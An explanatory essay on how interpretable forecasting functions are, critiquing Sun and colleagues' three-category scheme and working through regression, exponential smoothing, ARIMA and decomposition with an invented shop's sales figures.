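# Fully interpretable, partly interpretable and black-box forecasting functions

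## What a forecasting function is and what it means to read one

A forecasting function is a rule that turns known facts into a prediction of a number nobody has observed yet, such as a shop's sales next Saturday or a city's electricity demand tomorrow at noon. Statisticians and machine-learning engineers build these functions from past data. Some fit on one line and a shop manager could calculate them by hand, while others contain millions of numbers and no one can follow them from input to output. Retailers, banks and public agencies act on forecasts from both kinds, so many of them want to know how a forecast was produced as well as its value.

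*Improving Accuracy Without Losing Interpretability* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2022) sorts forecasting functions into fully interpretable, partly interpretable and black-box functions, based on how well people can understand them. The team came from Tsinghua University in Beijing, the Chinese online retailer JD.com and the University of California, Berkeley. Whether their classification is sound depends a good deal on what counts as a formula and what counts as understanding one.

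### Features, parameters and closed forms

Sun and colleagues write every data-driven forecast the same way:

forecast = f(features)

A feature is one input to the function, and f is the rule that combines the inputs. Typical features in sales forecasting are the average sales over the past 7, 14 or 28 days and a yes-or-no value for whether a festival falls on the day. Forecasters in other trades call features predictors, drivers or explanatory variables, which the textbook chapter *Causal models and predictors* lists as names for the same thing.

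The choice of features already limits what a reader can learn from a forecasting function. In *Forecasting data and methods*, Hyndman and Athanasopoulos write the hourly electricity demand of a hot region as a function of temperature, the strength of the economy, population, time of day and day of the week. They then write a second function whose only features are the demand in earlier hours. The second may forecast as well or better, but a reader can't learn from it how a heatwave affects demand. Both functions include an error term, which stands for chance and every influence the forecaster left out.

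To read a function, people also need to understand its features. In *Terminology*, the glossary of a textbook on interpretable machine learning, Molnar assumes that features are easy to understand, like the temperature on a given day, but calls this "a big assumption". A simple rule for combining the inputs will not help people much if they cannot tell what the inputs mean.

Take an invented shop, with sales figures small enough to check by hand:

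| | No promotion | Promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Weekday | 100 | 140 |
| Weekend day | 120 | 200 |

The two features here are the kind of day and whether a promotion is running. A promotion adds 40 sales on a weekday and 80 at the weekend. Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. Molnar's chapter *Feature Interaction* has a table with the same structure for house prices, in which a good location adds 50,000 to the price of a small house and 150,000 to that of a big one.

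Write "weekend" as 1 for a weekend day and 0 for a weekday, and "promotion" as 1 or 0 in the same way. One line then reproduces the whole table:

sales = 100 + 20 × weekend + 40 × promotion + 40 × weekend × promotion

The numbers 100, 20, 40 and 40 are the parameters, the numbers inside a function that someone sets from data. The last term, the interaction, adds 40 only when both features equal 1. Without it, the formula would give 160 for a promoted Saturday, 40 too few. Using percentages would also give too few. A weekend adds 20 percent to a plain weekday's sales and a promotion adds 40 percent, so multiplying the two increases gives 100 × 1.2 × 1.4 = 168 instead of 200.

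That line is a closed-form expression, a formula written with finitely many standard operations. Mathematicians have no agreed list of which operations are standard. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), in its rule for acceptable answers to mathematics problems, allows ordinary numbers, constants such as π, exponentials, logarithms, trigonometric functions and a range of more specialised functions. It excludes infinite series, limits and unevaluated integrals. A closed-form expression can have four terms or four million, so a function that has one is not necessarily easy to read.

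One function can also be written in several ways. The table above, the formula, and the instruction "at the weekend, forecast 200 with a promotion and 120 without; on a weekday, 140 with and 100 without" all describe the same function, because they give the same forecast for each combination of day type and promotion. A manager may still find one easier to use than another.

### The function and the algorithm that produced it

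A training algorithm finds a function's parameters from past data. Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* describes the algorithm as taking in a large collection of past inputs with their known outputs and returning a model, which can then predict the output for a new input. "Model" here means the fitted function, but people also use the word for the algorithm or for a whole family of possible functions, which causes a lot of confusion about interpretability.

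The shop shows why the two need separate names. A common training algorithm, least squares, picks the parameters that make the sum of the squared forecast errors as small as possible. Suppose the shop's records hold equally many days of each of the four kinds. If the forecaster allows an interaction term, least squares returns exactly the formula above. If the forecaster leaves that term out, the same algorithm on the same records returns

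sales = 90 + 40 × weekend + 60 × promotion

which misses by 10 on every kind of day. A statistician could know everything there is to know about least squares and still have no idea, from that knowledge alone, what a promotion does in this shop. The shorter formula is also the easier one to read, and anyone who reads it will conclude that a promotion adds 60, which is wrong for weekdays and wrong for weekends.

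People can understand a training algorithm without understanding the function it produces, or the reverse. In *Scope of Interpretability*, Molnar gives the example of an engineer who can explain that training an image-recognition network produces edge detectors in the lowest layers, but who doesn't understand any particular trained network or any of its predictions. Lipton points out that training a linear model provably reaches a unique solution, even on unseen data, while the training methods of deep learning have no such guarantee. Examining a fitted function requires that function and some data. To examine the training procedure, one can repeat it on different portions of the data and see how the result varies, as the lecture slides *Dimensions of Interpretability* suggest. Sun and colleagues consider both the function and the algorithm, asking whether the function has a readable expression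 and whether people can follow the algorithm step by step.

### The whole function or a single forecast

A manager might ask why the forecast for this Saturday is 200, or how promotions affect sales. Researchers call an answer to the first question local because it is about one forecast, and an answer to the second global because it is about the entire function.

By Lipton's strictest standard, a person understands a whole function only if they can work through every calculation from the inputs and parameters to the prediction in a reasonable time. The shop formula easily meets this standard, but Molnar doubts that many other functions do. He argues in *Scope of Interpretability* that nobody can really picture a linear formula with five features, and that in practice people look at one part at a time, such as a single weight. García-García, Hidalgo and Sandubete (2025) write in *Explainable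 Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* that the classic attraction of linear models in economics is that one coefficient gives the amount by which investment falls when interest rates rise by a unit, other things being equal, whatever the values of the inputs. Once a formula contains an interaction, a single coefficient may no longer give the effect in every case. In the shop formula, the 40 in front of "promotion" is the effect on weekdays only.

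A single forecast is often easier to read than the whole function. In Molnar's example, the price of a flat may depend on its size in a complicated way across the whole market, but for one flat of 100 square metres, adding or removing ten square metres may change the price almost linearly. This is a fair argument for local explanations, but an explanation of one forecast may not hold for another. A manager could correctly learn from Saturday's forecast that the promotion adds 80 units, and then order 40 too many by assuming the same for a promoted Tuesday.

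Even for Saturday alone, the promotion's share of the 200 depends on the comparison used. Compared with an unpromoted Saturday, the promotion adds 80. If we start from a plain weekday and add the promotion first, then the weekend, the promotion adds 40 and the weekend adds 60. Both calculations are correct. They differ because an extra 40 arises only when the two features occur together. Dividing that 40 between them requires a convention, and researchers call the methods that do this attribution methods.

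### Readable as it stands or explained afterwards

The shop formula is its own explanation. When a function is too large to read, people use a separate method to compute an explanation after training. Lipton distinguishes these two cases as transparency and "post hoc" interpretation, and *Interpretability in Deep Time Series Models Demands Semantic Alignment* (2026) divides forecasting methods into the same two groups.

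*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (Kechyn, 2026) gives an example of after-the-fact explanation. Kechyn trained one neural network on 174,685 sales series from the grocery chain Corporación Favorita. To explain a forecast, the method first replaces all the inputs with neutral values, then restores the true values one group at a time and records how much the forecast changes at each step. The starting value plus these changes equals the final forecast exactly. The method doesn't require looking inside the network, so a company can apply it to a forecaster already in use, without retraining or replacing it.

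Reading a function directly and explaining it after the fact can overlap. Molnar notes in *Methods Overview* that multiplying each coefficient of a linear formula by its feature's value and subtracting the average of that product gives Shapley values, which most people regard as an after-the-fact method. The main difference is that a reader of a separate explanation has to trust that it matches what the function does, a property researchers call faithfulness, while a reader of a short formula sees the function itself.

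### Why forecasters want to read their functions

Hyndman and Athanasopoulos remark that a forecaster may mainly want to know what will happen, not why. But in some situations a good record of accuracy is not enough.

One reason to read a model is to find its errors. In *Goals of Interpretability*, Molnar retells a well-known medical case in which a model predicted that pneumonia patients were less likely to die if they also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals treated asthma patients earlier and more aggressively, but it was a dangerous guide to who needed urgent care. The researchers found it only because they could read the model. Accuracy tests are poor at catching such errors. The shortcuts that Molnar collects in the book's *Introduction*, such as telling wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, did not lower the models' scores on test data.

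Other people need reasons they can check or pass on. Molnar entered a competition to forecast water supply that also required reports explaining the forecasts to hydrologists and officials. An unusually low forecast could oblige those officials to issue drought plans and reallocate water. If the explanation contradicted what they knew about the region, they would have grounds to investigate before acting. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (Belle and Papantonis, 2020) also lists the risk analysts who must approve a model before a company uses it and the regulators who inspect it later.

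In retail, the most common reason to read a forecasting function is planning. Grocers throw food away when they order too much and have empty shelves when they order too little, so it matters whether a high forecast comes from a trend, a weekly pattern or a promotion. Merchants also want to know how much a promotion they have not yet run would add to sales. Reading the function correctly may not be enough to tell them. Kechyn warns that a large contribution from the promotion input shows that the network relies on that input, but not that promotions cause sales.

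Iyer (2026), in *Auditing World-Model Explanations in Retail Forecasting*, measured how far a forecaster's estimate of a promotion's effect can differ from the true effect. Iyer generated artificial store data in which the true effect of every promotion was known and the simulated merchants, like real ones, promoted more often in weeks when demand was already high. A neural forecaster built to split each forecast into ordinary sales and the extra sales from the promotion estimated the extra at 1.33 to 1.40 times its true size. It still picked the right weeks to promote, but stock ordered using its figures would have been off by 44 to 48 percent of the promotion's true effect.

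## The three-category view and its tests

Sun and colleagues, who first posted their work as a working paper on 1 November 2022, defend their own forecasting method, in which a neural network adjusts a sum of readable components. Forecasters commonly assume that adding machine learning to a readable method makes it less readable. Sun and colleagues blame this assumption on vague definitions of interpretability. One definition they discuss equates interpretability with how far people can understand the reasons for an output, and another with the ability to extract relationships from data or from a model. A forecaster who accepts both definitions may still not know which of two functions is more interpretable.

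### Inputs and functions

Their definition has two parts. Input interpretability is the proportion of features that have a specific meaning and people can understand directly. Any other features only make the forecast more accurate. Function interpretability concerns the rule f. A forecast is interpretable if and only if every feature is interpretable and the function is fully interpretable.

Both conditions matter. Suppose the invented shop replaces "promotion" in its formula with "score 17", a number that another program computes from web traffic. The arithmetic is as short as before, but the manager can no longer learn from it what a promotion does. Now suppose the shop uses 500 decision trees to combine twenty meaningful features. The manager knows what each feature means but cannot see how the features produce the forecast.

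*Criteria for Classifying Forecasting Methods* (2022) supports requiring readable inputs. Many accurate forecasting methods heavily transform the raw data before passing it to the main model, and most of these transformations are hard to interpret. A simple main model is then interpretable only in terms of its direct inputs, which may mean little to anyone. Applied strictly, the rule of Sun and colleagues would exclude many regressions from the interpretable group.

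### Three questions about the function

Sun and colleagues sort forecasting functions by asking whether each function has a mathematical expression, whether that expression is simple enough to understand directly, and whether people can break the corresponding algorithm into interpretable steps.

Sun and colleagues answer yes to all three questions for structural models. For example, a manager can write down and read the shop formula, and a statistician can explain how least squares arrived at its numbers. For rule-based algorithms, they answer yes to the first and third questions but no to the second. These algorithms include random forests, which average many decision trees, and XGBoost, which builds trees one after another and adds their outputs. People can follow the individual steps but cannot understand the combined result. For neural networks, the answer to all three questions is no.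 According to Sun and colleagues, no closed-form mathematics expresses these networks, and people usually understand neither how the algorithm generates the function nor what comes out of it.

A single decision tree of limited depth counts as fully interpretable, and few people would dispute this. The shop's sales table, written as an instruction to check the day and then the promotion, is such a tree. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) also gives a small decision tree as its example of a model that maps inputs to outputs in an intuitive way.

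Tree ensembles are "at least partly interpretable", so a very small one could be fully interpretable. Sun and colleagues expect few such cases in practice, because accurate ensembles usually need many features. More features make the inputs harder to understand and add branches and trees to the function.

Transformers are harder to classify. They are neural networks built around self-attention, an operation that calculates how much weight each part of the input gets when the network processes another part. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that self-attention has a precise mathematical expression and that transformers are somewhat more interpretable than older networks. They still call them black boxes, since self-attention usually sits between other modules that nobody can read. This is partly reasonable, because one readable step in a long calculation doesn't make the result readable. But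 a precise formula for part of the network didn't change their classification, so the classification depends on the other parts having no formula, or on something besides formulas.

### Why they reject size as the measure

Sun and colleagues consider it improper in many cases to call a function more interpretable because it has fewer parameters or, for a tree, fewer layers, though counting these would be easier. For example, people usually regard a network with a single layer of 64 units (the small calculations that make up a layer) as less interpretable than one with 32 units, but nobody understands either network.

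In a simple network with ten features, each unit has ten weights and a constant, and the output has one weight per unit and another constant. The 32-unit network therefore has 385 parameters and the 64-unit network has 769. Judged by parameter count, the smaller network would be about twice as interpretable, but a manager would understand it no better from reading 385 numbers than the larger one from reading 769.

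The argument is good for functions that are already too large to read, but much weaker for small ones. A regression with four terms is easier to understand than one with forty, so the number of terms does help predict whether a reader will understand it. Sun and colleagues rely on size themselves when they require a single tree to have "limited depth" or a limited number of nodes. Their example therefore shows that size stops mattering beyond some point, and the scheme still needs to specify that point.

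The three-category scheme doesn't specify when a tree becomes too complex to understand directly. A tree with three yes-or-no questions on the way to each forecast can have up to 8 endings, and a tree with ten can have up to 1,024. The cutoff is presumably somewhere between these, but two people applying the scheme could put it in different places without breaking a rule.

The argument about size is also a problem for the middle category. Sun and colleagues concede that trees with a depth of about a hundred are only negligibly more interpretable than neural networks. Under the three questions, though, such a tree is still partly interpretable and ranks above every network, because it has an expression and comes from an algorithm with readable steps. If a 32-unit and a 64-unit network belong together because people understand neither, the very deep tree would belong with them for the same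 reason.

### Simple enough for whom?

Even with a threshold, whether a function can be understood depends on who is trying to understand it. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023) treats interpretability as a matter of degree, proportional to a given person's capacity to understand how a predictor reaches its decisions by considering only the predictor itself. The degree also varies with the task, and the paper calls interpretability subjective and hard to quantify objectively. In this usage, a black box is just a predictor with a very low degree of interpretability.

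*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) offers a more exact version. A function is interpretable to a user if translating its output into the user's terms always gives the same answer as translating its inputs into those terms and having the user reason from them. For example, the shop formula adds 40 sales for a promotion on a weekday and 80 at the weekend. A manager who believes the same will always agree with the formula about the effect of a promotion, but a manager who believes that a promotion always adds 60 will not. On this definition, interpretability is a spectrum, and any function is interpretable in principle, because a user might one day learn to reason the way it works.

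Fixed categories are still useful, although these definitions make them look less secure. Nearly everyone can read the shop formula, and nobody can read a network with billions of parameters, whatever their training. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* states that researchers have no consensus on exact technical definitions but that the rough idea is not in dispute. People are more likely to disagree about a regression with thirty terms, which an economist might call fully interpretable and a store manager might not.

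A reader can also feel that they understand a formula without understanding it. *Criteria for Classifying Forecasting Methods* calls the simplicity of linear models "deceptive". Adding a feature correlated with those already in the formula changes the meaning of the existing coefficients. The shop's promotion coefficient changed in the same way when the forecaster left out the interaction, which made the formula easier to read but misleading. Sun and colleagues ask whether people can understand the expression directly, and a reader may confidently answer yes while drawing a false conclusion from it.

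### The patterns without a category

Three yes-or-no questions have eight possible combinations of answers. Two of these make no sense, because an expression that does not exist cannot be simple. That leaves six, and Sun and colleagues use three of them:

| Has an expression | Expression is simple | Algorithm has readable steps | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fully interpretable |
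| Yes | No | Yes | Partly interpretable |
| No | No | No | Black box |
| Yes | Yes | No | None |
| Yes | No | No | None |
| No | No | Yes | None |

It is easy to find functions that might fall into these gaps. For example, an opaque program might search through millions of formulas and return the shop formula. The formula has a simple expression, which the manager can read and check against the sales records, but nobody can follow the algorithm that found it. Sun and colleagues would probably call it fully interpretable, since they write that their definition mainly concerns the interpretation of results and allows black-box modules inside an algorithm. They need to allow these modules because, in their own method, a neural network produces the weights of the final sum. But then it is unclear why the top category requires a "yes" about the algorithm's steps.

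The opposite case is a procedure that people can follow but that has no convenient formula. STL, a method for splitting a series into trend, season and remainder, comes close. It starts with a trend of zero, smooths the data to estimate the season, removes the season, smooths again to estimate the trend, and repeats until it meets a stopping condition. Each step is clear, but few people would try to write the whole procedure as one expression. Sun and colleagues avoid this by treating the finished trend and season as features, so the function is a sum of components and is easy to read.

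This makes the answer depend on where the forecaster draws the line between the features and the function. In an extreme case, a forecaster could treat a neural network's entire forecast as a single feature called "expected sales". People know what expected sales are, and the remaining function, forecast = expected sales, is very simple. Nobody would accept this as an interpretable forecast, but the definition doesn't explicitly rule it out. It needs to do so if forecasters can move a calculation from the function to the inputs whenever it is too complicated to read.

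### If networks have an expression

The remaining gap, for functions with a complicated expression and an unreadable algorithm, matters most. Once training has fixed its parameters, an ordinary neural network is a finite chain of weighted sums and simple operations, so it has a mathematical expression in the usual sense of the term. If that is right, the first of the three answers for networks changes from no to yes, and the other two remain no.

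For tree ensembles, the answers are yes, no and yes. Both kinds of function now have an expression that is too complicated to read, and only the question about the algorithm's steps separates them. A forecaster who ignored that question, believing that results matter more than procedures, would be left with two categories, readable and unreadable functions.

The question about steps is a poor basis for so much of the scheme. It asks whether people can separate an algorithm into *interpretable* steps, which uses the word the scheme is supposed to define. It is also unclear which algorithm it refers to. When Sun and colleagues discuss trees, they speak of identified rules for generating the model, which suggests the training algorithm. For a network, the question would then be whether a person can follow the repeated small corrections that set its parameters. Other passages could refer to the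 calculation that turns one set of inputs into one forecast. People can follow each step of that calculation both in a tree ensemble, where a step is a comparison such as "is it the weekend?", and in a network, where it is a multiplication or an addition.

A better reason for separating the two, which Sun and colleagues do not spell out, is that a comparison in a tree usually uses a feature that people recognise, while the numbers inside a network usually have no name. A better test might therefore be whether each step means something to the people who use the forecast. Trees would probably still do better on that test, but by a margin that depends on the features and the size of the ensemble.

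Support vector machines show how the placements can go wrong when nobody works through the questions. Sun and colleagues list them as an example of neural networks, which they are not. A support vector machine keeps some of the past cases from its training data and forecasts by comparing the new case with each of them:

forecast = constant + sum of (weight × similarity to a past case)

This formula is finite, but with hundreds of past cases it is too long to read. With the simplest measure of similarity, however, it reduces to an ordinary linear formula with one weight per feature. Some support vector machines therefore belong with linear regression, and others belong in one of the lower categories. The mislabelling occurs in a passing list and may just be a slip, and the rest of the scheme does not depend on it.

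It does illustrate a wider problem. The questions are about a function, while the typical examples are whole families of algorithms. A neural network of any size trained on the invented shop's two yes-or-no features can receive only four different inputs, so four numbers describe everything it will ever forecast. If it has learned the sales table correctly, it is the same function as the shop formula, and a manager can read it by printing those four numbers. Twenty yes-or-no features have 1,048,576 combinations, too many for printing to help. Knowing that a function is a neural network is a good guide to its category, since few forecasters use one for two features, but it does not determine the category.

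### A quantitative definition?

Sun and colleagues call their definition quantitative and say that it makes different algorithms comparable. But only the input part produces a number, the proportion of features that are meaningful, and it counts every feature equally. Suppose a forecaster uses ten features, nine of them meaningful and the tenth an opaque score that accounts for most of the forecast. Input interpretability is 90 percent. Adding ten more meaningful features that hardly affect the result, such as the day of the month, raises input interpretability to 95 percent, though the forecast is no easier to understand.

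The final rule then uses the number only to check whether it is 100 percent. The scheme also has no way to trade the two parts off against each other. For example, it cannot rank a linear formula with half its features readable, which does better on the function, against a tree ensemble with every feature readable, which does better on the inputs. It classes neither as interpretable. The function categories are ordered from fully interpretable to black box, but the scheme does not define distances between them, so it cannot be used to measure how much interpretability a company loses by moving down a category.

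The paper's experiments measure forecast errors on JD.com's sales and on electricity use, not how well managers or analysts understand the different functions. The three categories rest on the judgement of Sun and colleagues about what people can understand. That judgement is surely right for many functions, but a ranking based on judgement does not justify the word "quantitative".

### What later work did with the scheme

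No research paper by another team appears to have adopted the three categories. Forecasting researchers have continued to use several definitions, including the kind that Sun and colleagues found too vague. *DANLIP* (2023), which appeared about a month after their December version, separates methods that are interpretable by design from methods that require a separate explanation, and presents a neural network of the first kind. *Disentangling Structured Components* (2023) defines interpretability as the degree to which a person can understand the cause of a decision. It then assesses its network by how well the network predicts each component of a series, but a function that nobody can read could also pass this test.

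In 2024, *A Comprehensive Survey of Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* still reported no universally accepted definition of interpretability. Its own definition concerns a model's internal workings, whereas Sun and colleagues emphasize results. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) again pursued both accuracy and interpretability, using a polynomial-based method, in *Towards Accurate and Interpretable Time-series Forecasting*, so the practical problem remains after this attempt to define it.

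The three categories have not been used much more at JD.com. JD Retail Technology's *Explainable AI Forecasting and End-to-End Inventory Management in JD's Smart Supply Chain*, a company article that survives in a republished summary, links to the 2022 paper and promotes its forecasting method. But it groups XGBoost with two kinds of neural network and describes current machine-learning models as often being black boxes. The summary omits the middle category, though the original article may not have. *Supercharged by Advanced Analytics, JD.com Attains Agility, Resilience, and Shared Value*, by Hu, Qi and colleagues (2024), describes a recurrent neural network that recommends how much stock to order. Three of its authors also co-wrote the 2022 paper, but its reference list does not include that paper.

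Five of the six original authors also took part in a later project that went further in the same direction. In *TimeHF*, Qi, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with 300 million, 1.6 billion and 6 billion parameters, all black boxes by the 2022 scheme. JD.com began using their model in December 2024 to reorder stock automatically for 20,000 products, and they report that its accuracy was 33.21 percent better than the previous system's. *TimeHF* does not cite the 2022 paper either. The team still used readable components to create artificial training data for the transformers, by separately forecasting the baseline, season, promotion and holiday effects of past sales series.

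## Structural models: a short formula with named terms

Structural models have a short formula whose terms have stated meanings, such as trend, season or promotion effect. Sun and colleagues classify them as fully interpretable and give linear regression, exponential smoothing and ARIMA as examples. They see a similar advantage in methods that add up components, such as STL and Prophet.

Other people use "structural" differently. Statisticians who follow Andrew Harvey use "structural time-series model" for a narrower group of models, whose level, slope and seasonal pattern are hidden quantities that drift randomly from one period to the next. *Forecasting* (2020), a long survey of the field, lists these models among the ways to split a series into components. Economists usually mean a model of behaviour, with equations, sometimes hundreds of them, for how households and firms respond to prices,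 incomes and policies. They often contrast these models with ARIMA, which Sun and colleagues count as structural. *Operational Research* (2023) uses the word for models that forecast many variables at once. So a manager who hears that a forecast comes from a structural model can't assume that its formula is short.

### Linear regression

A linear regression multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results:

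forecast = constant + coefficient 1 × feature 1 + coefficient 2 × feature 2 + …

Each coefficient is the amount by which the forecast changes when that feature rises by one and the others stay the same. For the invented shop, least squares without an interaction term gave

forecast = 90 + 60 × promotion + 40 × weekend

The formula starts from 90 for an ordinary weekday, adds 60 if a promotion is running, and adds 40 at the weekend. The 60 is the average of the promotion's effects on weekdays (40) and at weekends (80). The 40 added at the weekend is the average of the weekend's effects without a promotion (20) and with one (60).

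| Kind of day | Actual sales | Forecast | Actual minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday, no promotion | 100 | 90 | +10 |
| Weekday, promotion | 140 | 150 | −10 |
| Weekend, no promotion | 120 | 130 | −10 |
| Weekend, promotion | 200 | 190 | +10 |

The forecast is too low when both features apply or neither does, and too high when only one does. Changing the three numbers can't remove all four errors, because the formula has to add the same amount for a promotion on every kind of day.

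This regression passes all three tests of Sun and colleagues, but its coefficients depend on the shop's calendar as well as its customers. The records contain equal numbers of each kind of day. If they instead covered ordinary weeks, with five weekdays for every two weekend days and promotions on half of each, the promotion coefficient would fall from 60 to about 51 even if customers behaved the same way, because weekdays would count for more in the average.

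A forecaster can add the missing interaction and keep the formula short. *Explainable boosted linear regression for time series forecasting* (Ilic, Görgülü and colleagues, 2020) starts with a simple linear model and uses a decision tree to find the group of cases with the largest errors. It adds a yes-or-no feature for that group, fits the model again, and repeats. If we start from the shop's average of 140, the largest error is 60, on promoted weekend days, so the new feature is "weekend and promotion". Once the formula also includes the two original features, least squares gives the exact four-term formula for the shop. A manager can read each new feature as a rule, but adding one can change the coefficients of the others.

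Correlated features are a more serious problem for the reader. Sun and colleagues point out that price discounts and advertising always occur together in the same promotion. Imagine a shop that sells 100 on days with neither and 140 on days with both, and that has advertised without a discount only once, on a rainy day when it sold 95. Least squares returns

forecast = 100 + 45 × discount − 5 × advertising

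A manager would conclude that advertising drives customers away. If that one day had been sunny and the shop had sold 115, the formula would have been

forecast = 100 + 25 × discount + 15 × advertising

One day's weather has changed the sign of a coefficient. Both formulas still forecast 100 for a day with neither a discount nor advertising and 140 for a day with both, so their accuracy on ordinary days doesn't reveal the problem. But for a discount without advertising, they forecast 145 and 125. *Correlation, causation and forecasting* likewise says that overlapping features do little harm to the forecast itself, but matter when someone wants to know each feature's contribution or compare scenarios.

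Regressions can also become too long to read. Twenty features form 190 pairs, so a forecaster who includes every pairwise interaction has 211 parameters, counting the constant. Retailers may have the past sales of thousands of other products as possible features. A common remedy, described in *Forecasting*, is to compress them into a few blends before fitting the regression. This shortens the formula, but each input is a mixture of many products' sales and probably has no name that a manager would recognise. By Sun and colleagues' definition, the forecaster has improved function interpretability but reduced input interpretability.

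### Exponential smoothing

Exponential smoothing forecasts a series from its own past and gives recent observations more weight. *Forecasting* traces it to 1944, when Robert G. Brown used a mechanical computing device in work on locating submarines. The simplest version is

next forecast = α × latest sales + (1 − α) × latest forecast

where α is a number between 0 and 1. If α is 0.3, the forecast was 140 and the shop sold 150, the next forecast is 0.3 × 150 + 0.7 × 140 = 143. In other words, the forecast moves 30 percent of the way towards the latest sales figure. Working backwards, the latest day has a weight of 0.3, the day before 0.21, and the day before that 0.147.

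This version has no trend or season. As Goodwin recounts in *The Holt-Winters Approach to Exponential Smoothing*, C.C. Holt published the basis of the fuller method in 1957 and his student Peter Winters extended it in 1960. Tomorrow's forecast is now a sum of three parts:

forecast = level + trend + season

The level is the current size of sales with the weekly pattern removed, the trend is the expected change per day, and the season is the usual extra or shortfall for that day of the week. After each day, the method updates all three. Minitab's *What are the level, trend, and seasonal components for Winters' method?* gives these rules, with a separate smoothing constant for each part:

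new level = α × (sales − old season) + (1 − α) × (old level + old trend)

new trend = γ × (new level − old level) + (1 − γ) × old trend

new season = δ × (sales − new level) + (1 − δ) × old season

Suppose that on Friday night the level is 120, the trend is 1 and the seasonal value for Saturday is 19. The forecast for Saturday is 140, and the shop sells 150. With smoothing constants of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, the update is:

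| Part | Before | Calculation | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 120 | 0.3 × (150 − 19) + 0.7 × (120 + 1) | 124 |
| Trend | 1 | 0.1 × (124 − 120) + 0.9 × 1 | 1.3 |
| Season (Saturday) | 19 | 0.2 × (150 − 124) + 0.8 × 19 | 20.4 |

The forecast for Sunday is 124 + 1.3 plus the seasonal value for Sundays. A manager can follow all of this with a pocket calculator and see what the ten unexpected sales did to each part. Most of the correction went into the level, which is 124 instead of the 121 it would have been if the forecast had been right.

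The names are slightly less exact than they look. In the textbook chapter *Holt-Winters' seasonal method*, the rule for the season compares sales with the old level plus the old trend, not with the new level. With the same constants, that rule gives a Saturday value of 21.0 instead of 20.4. Two programs can therefore report different Saturday effects from the same records without either being wrong. Forecasters also choose whether to add the season or multiply by it. Adding suits a shop whose Saturday extra stays at about 20 sales as the shop grows, while multiplying suits one whose Saturdays stay about 15 percent busier.

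People can also read the wrong numbers. Software often prints the smoothing constants most prominently, and sometimes the one for trend or season is zero. NIST's *Triple Exponential Smoothing* warns that a zero means the program found no benefit in updating the starting value, not that the series has no trend or season. A shop with a trend constant of zero could still grow by five sales a day, so a manager needs to see the trend and season themselves.

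Despite these traps, exponential smoothing is probably the best example of a fully interpretable function. *Wielding Occam's razor* (2021) credits its popularity partly to its simple and intuitive mechanics, and describes a family of 30 versions that differ in how they treat error, trend and season. *Operations & Supply Chain Management* (2025) still lists it among the most popular approaches and notes that companies commonly adjust such forecasts by judgement afterwards. Named parts help with these adjustments, because a manager who sees that the forecast already includes 20 extra sales for Saturday is less likely to add them a second time.

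### ARIMA

ARIMA, short for autoregressive integrated moving average, also forecasts a series from its own past. The autoregressive part uses past values and the moving-average part uses past forecast errors. "Integrated" means that the forecaster first replaces the sales figures with the changes from one day to the next, a step called differencing, if sales have no stable average. An example with one term of each kind is

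tomorrow's change = 1 + 0.5 × today's change − 0.4 × today's forecast error

If sales rose from 140 to 150 today and today's forecast was 6 too low, the predicted change for tomorrow is 1 + 5 − 2.4 = 3.6, so the forecast is 153.6. The arithmetic is no harder than in the shop regression, and the formula has only three parameters.

It is much harder to say what the parameters mean. Written for sales instead of changes, the same function is

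forecast = 1 + 1.5 × today's sales − 0.5 × yesterday's sales − 0.4 × today's forecast error

The negative coefficient means that about half of the latest change tends to continue, though a manager might read it as saying that good sales yesterday will hurt sales tomorrow. The last term is harder still to interpret. MATILDA's *Moving-average models* describes a moving-average parameter as the delayed effect of a past random shock. But nobody records shocks, so the forecaster has to reconstruct them by running the function over the earlier data. *Moving Average Models* calls these terms less interpretable than autoregressive ones because a client can look up past sales but not past noise.

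Even choosing the number of terms takes expertise. Taylor and Letham (2017) write in *Forecasting at Scale* that when an automatic ARIMA forecast goes wrong, a typical analyst will not know how to change the maximum numbers of differences, past values and past errors. Many forecasters leave the choice to software that tries various combinations and picks one that balances fit against complexity.

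Simple exponential smoothing shows how much the wording of a formula matters, because it is also an ARIMA function. In the earlier example, the forecast was 140 and sales were 150, an error of 10. Smoothing gave 143, as does

next forecast = latest sales − 0.7 × latest error

since 150 − 7 = 143. *Forecasting* gives the general rule: simple smoothing is the ARIMA function with one difference, no past values and one past error, whose coefficient is α − 1. A manager can easily understand "move 30 percent of the way towards the latest figure". "A moving-average coefficient of −0.7 on differenced data" describes exactly the same function, and few managers would understand it. When Sun and colleagues ask whether a function's expression is simple enough to understand directly, the answer can therefore depend on which expression the forecaster prints. It would be better to ask whether the function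 has any expression that its users can understand. Simple smoothing clearly does, while an ARIMA function with several terms of each kind may not.

Adding a promotion to ARIMA creates another difficulty. Sun and colleagues write that classical methods like exponential smoothing and ARIMA cannot capture outside influences, but *Operations & Supply Chain Management* mentions extensions of both that do. One way to extend ARIMA is to put the promotion next to yesterday's sales:

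forecast = constant + 40 × promotion + 0.5 × yesterday's sales

The promotion adds 40 sales on its first day. On the second day it adds 60, because the previous day's 40 extra sales contribute another 20. The daily effect is 70 on the third day and approaches 80 in a long promotion. The coefficient of 40 is therefore the promotion's full effect only on the first day. R-bloggers' *The ARIMAX model muddle* (2010) instead recommends a regression whose errors follow an autoregressive and moving-average pattern. This version combines the same components differently and is easier to read, because the coefficient keeps its usual meaning of 40 extra sales on each promoted day. The two versions forecast about equally well.

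### Adding up trend, season and holidays

Decomposition methods split a series into components and give each a name. The classical version is simple enough to do by hand. For daily sales with a weekly pattern, average each run of seven days to estimate the trend, since every average includes one of each weekday. Subtract the trend from sales, and average what is left for all Mondays, all Tuesdays and so on to estimate the season. The rest is the remainder:

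sales = trend + season + remainder

STL ends with the same sum but calculates its components by repeated smoothing. It uses loess, which fits a small regression around each point and gives nearby observations more weight. Without computational shortcuts, one round of smoothing over ten years of monthly data would take 120 of these regressions, and STL smooths the data several times. R Documentation's *Seasonal Decomposition of Time Series by Loess* describes a widely used program that smooths all the January values together, then all the February values, and so on. Two passes through the season and the trend are usually enough.

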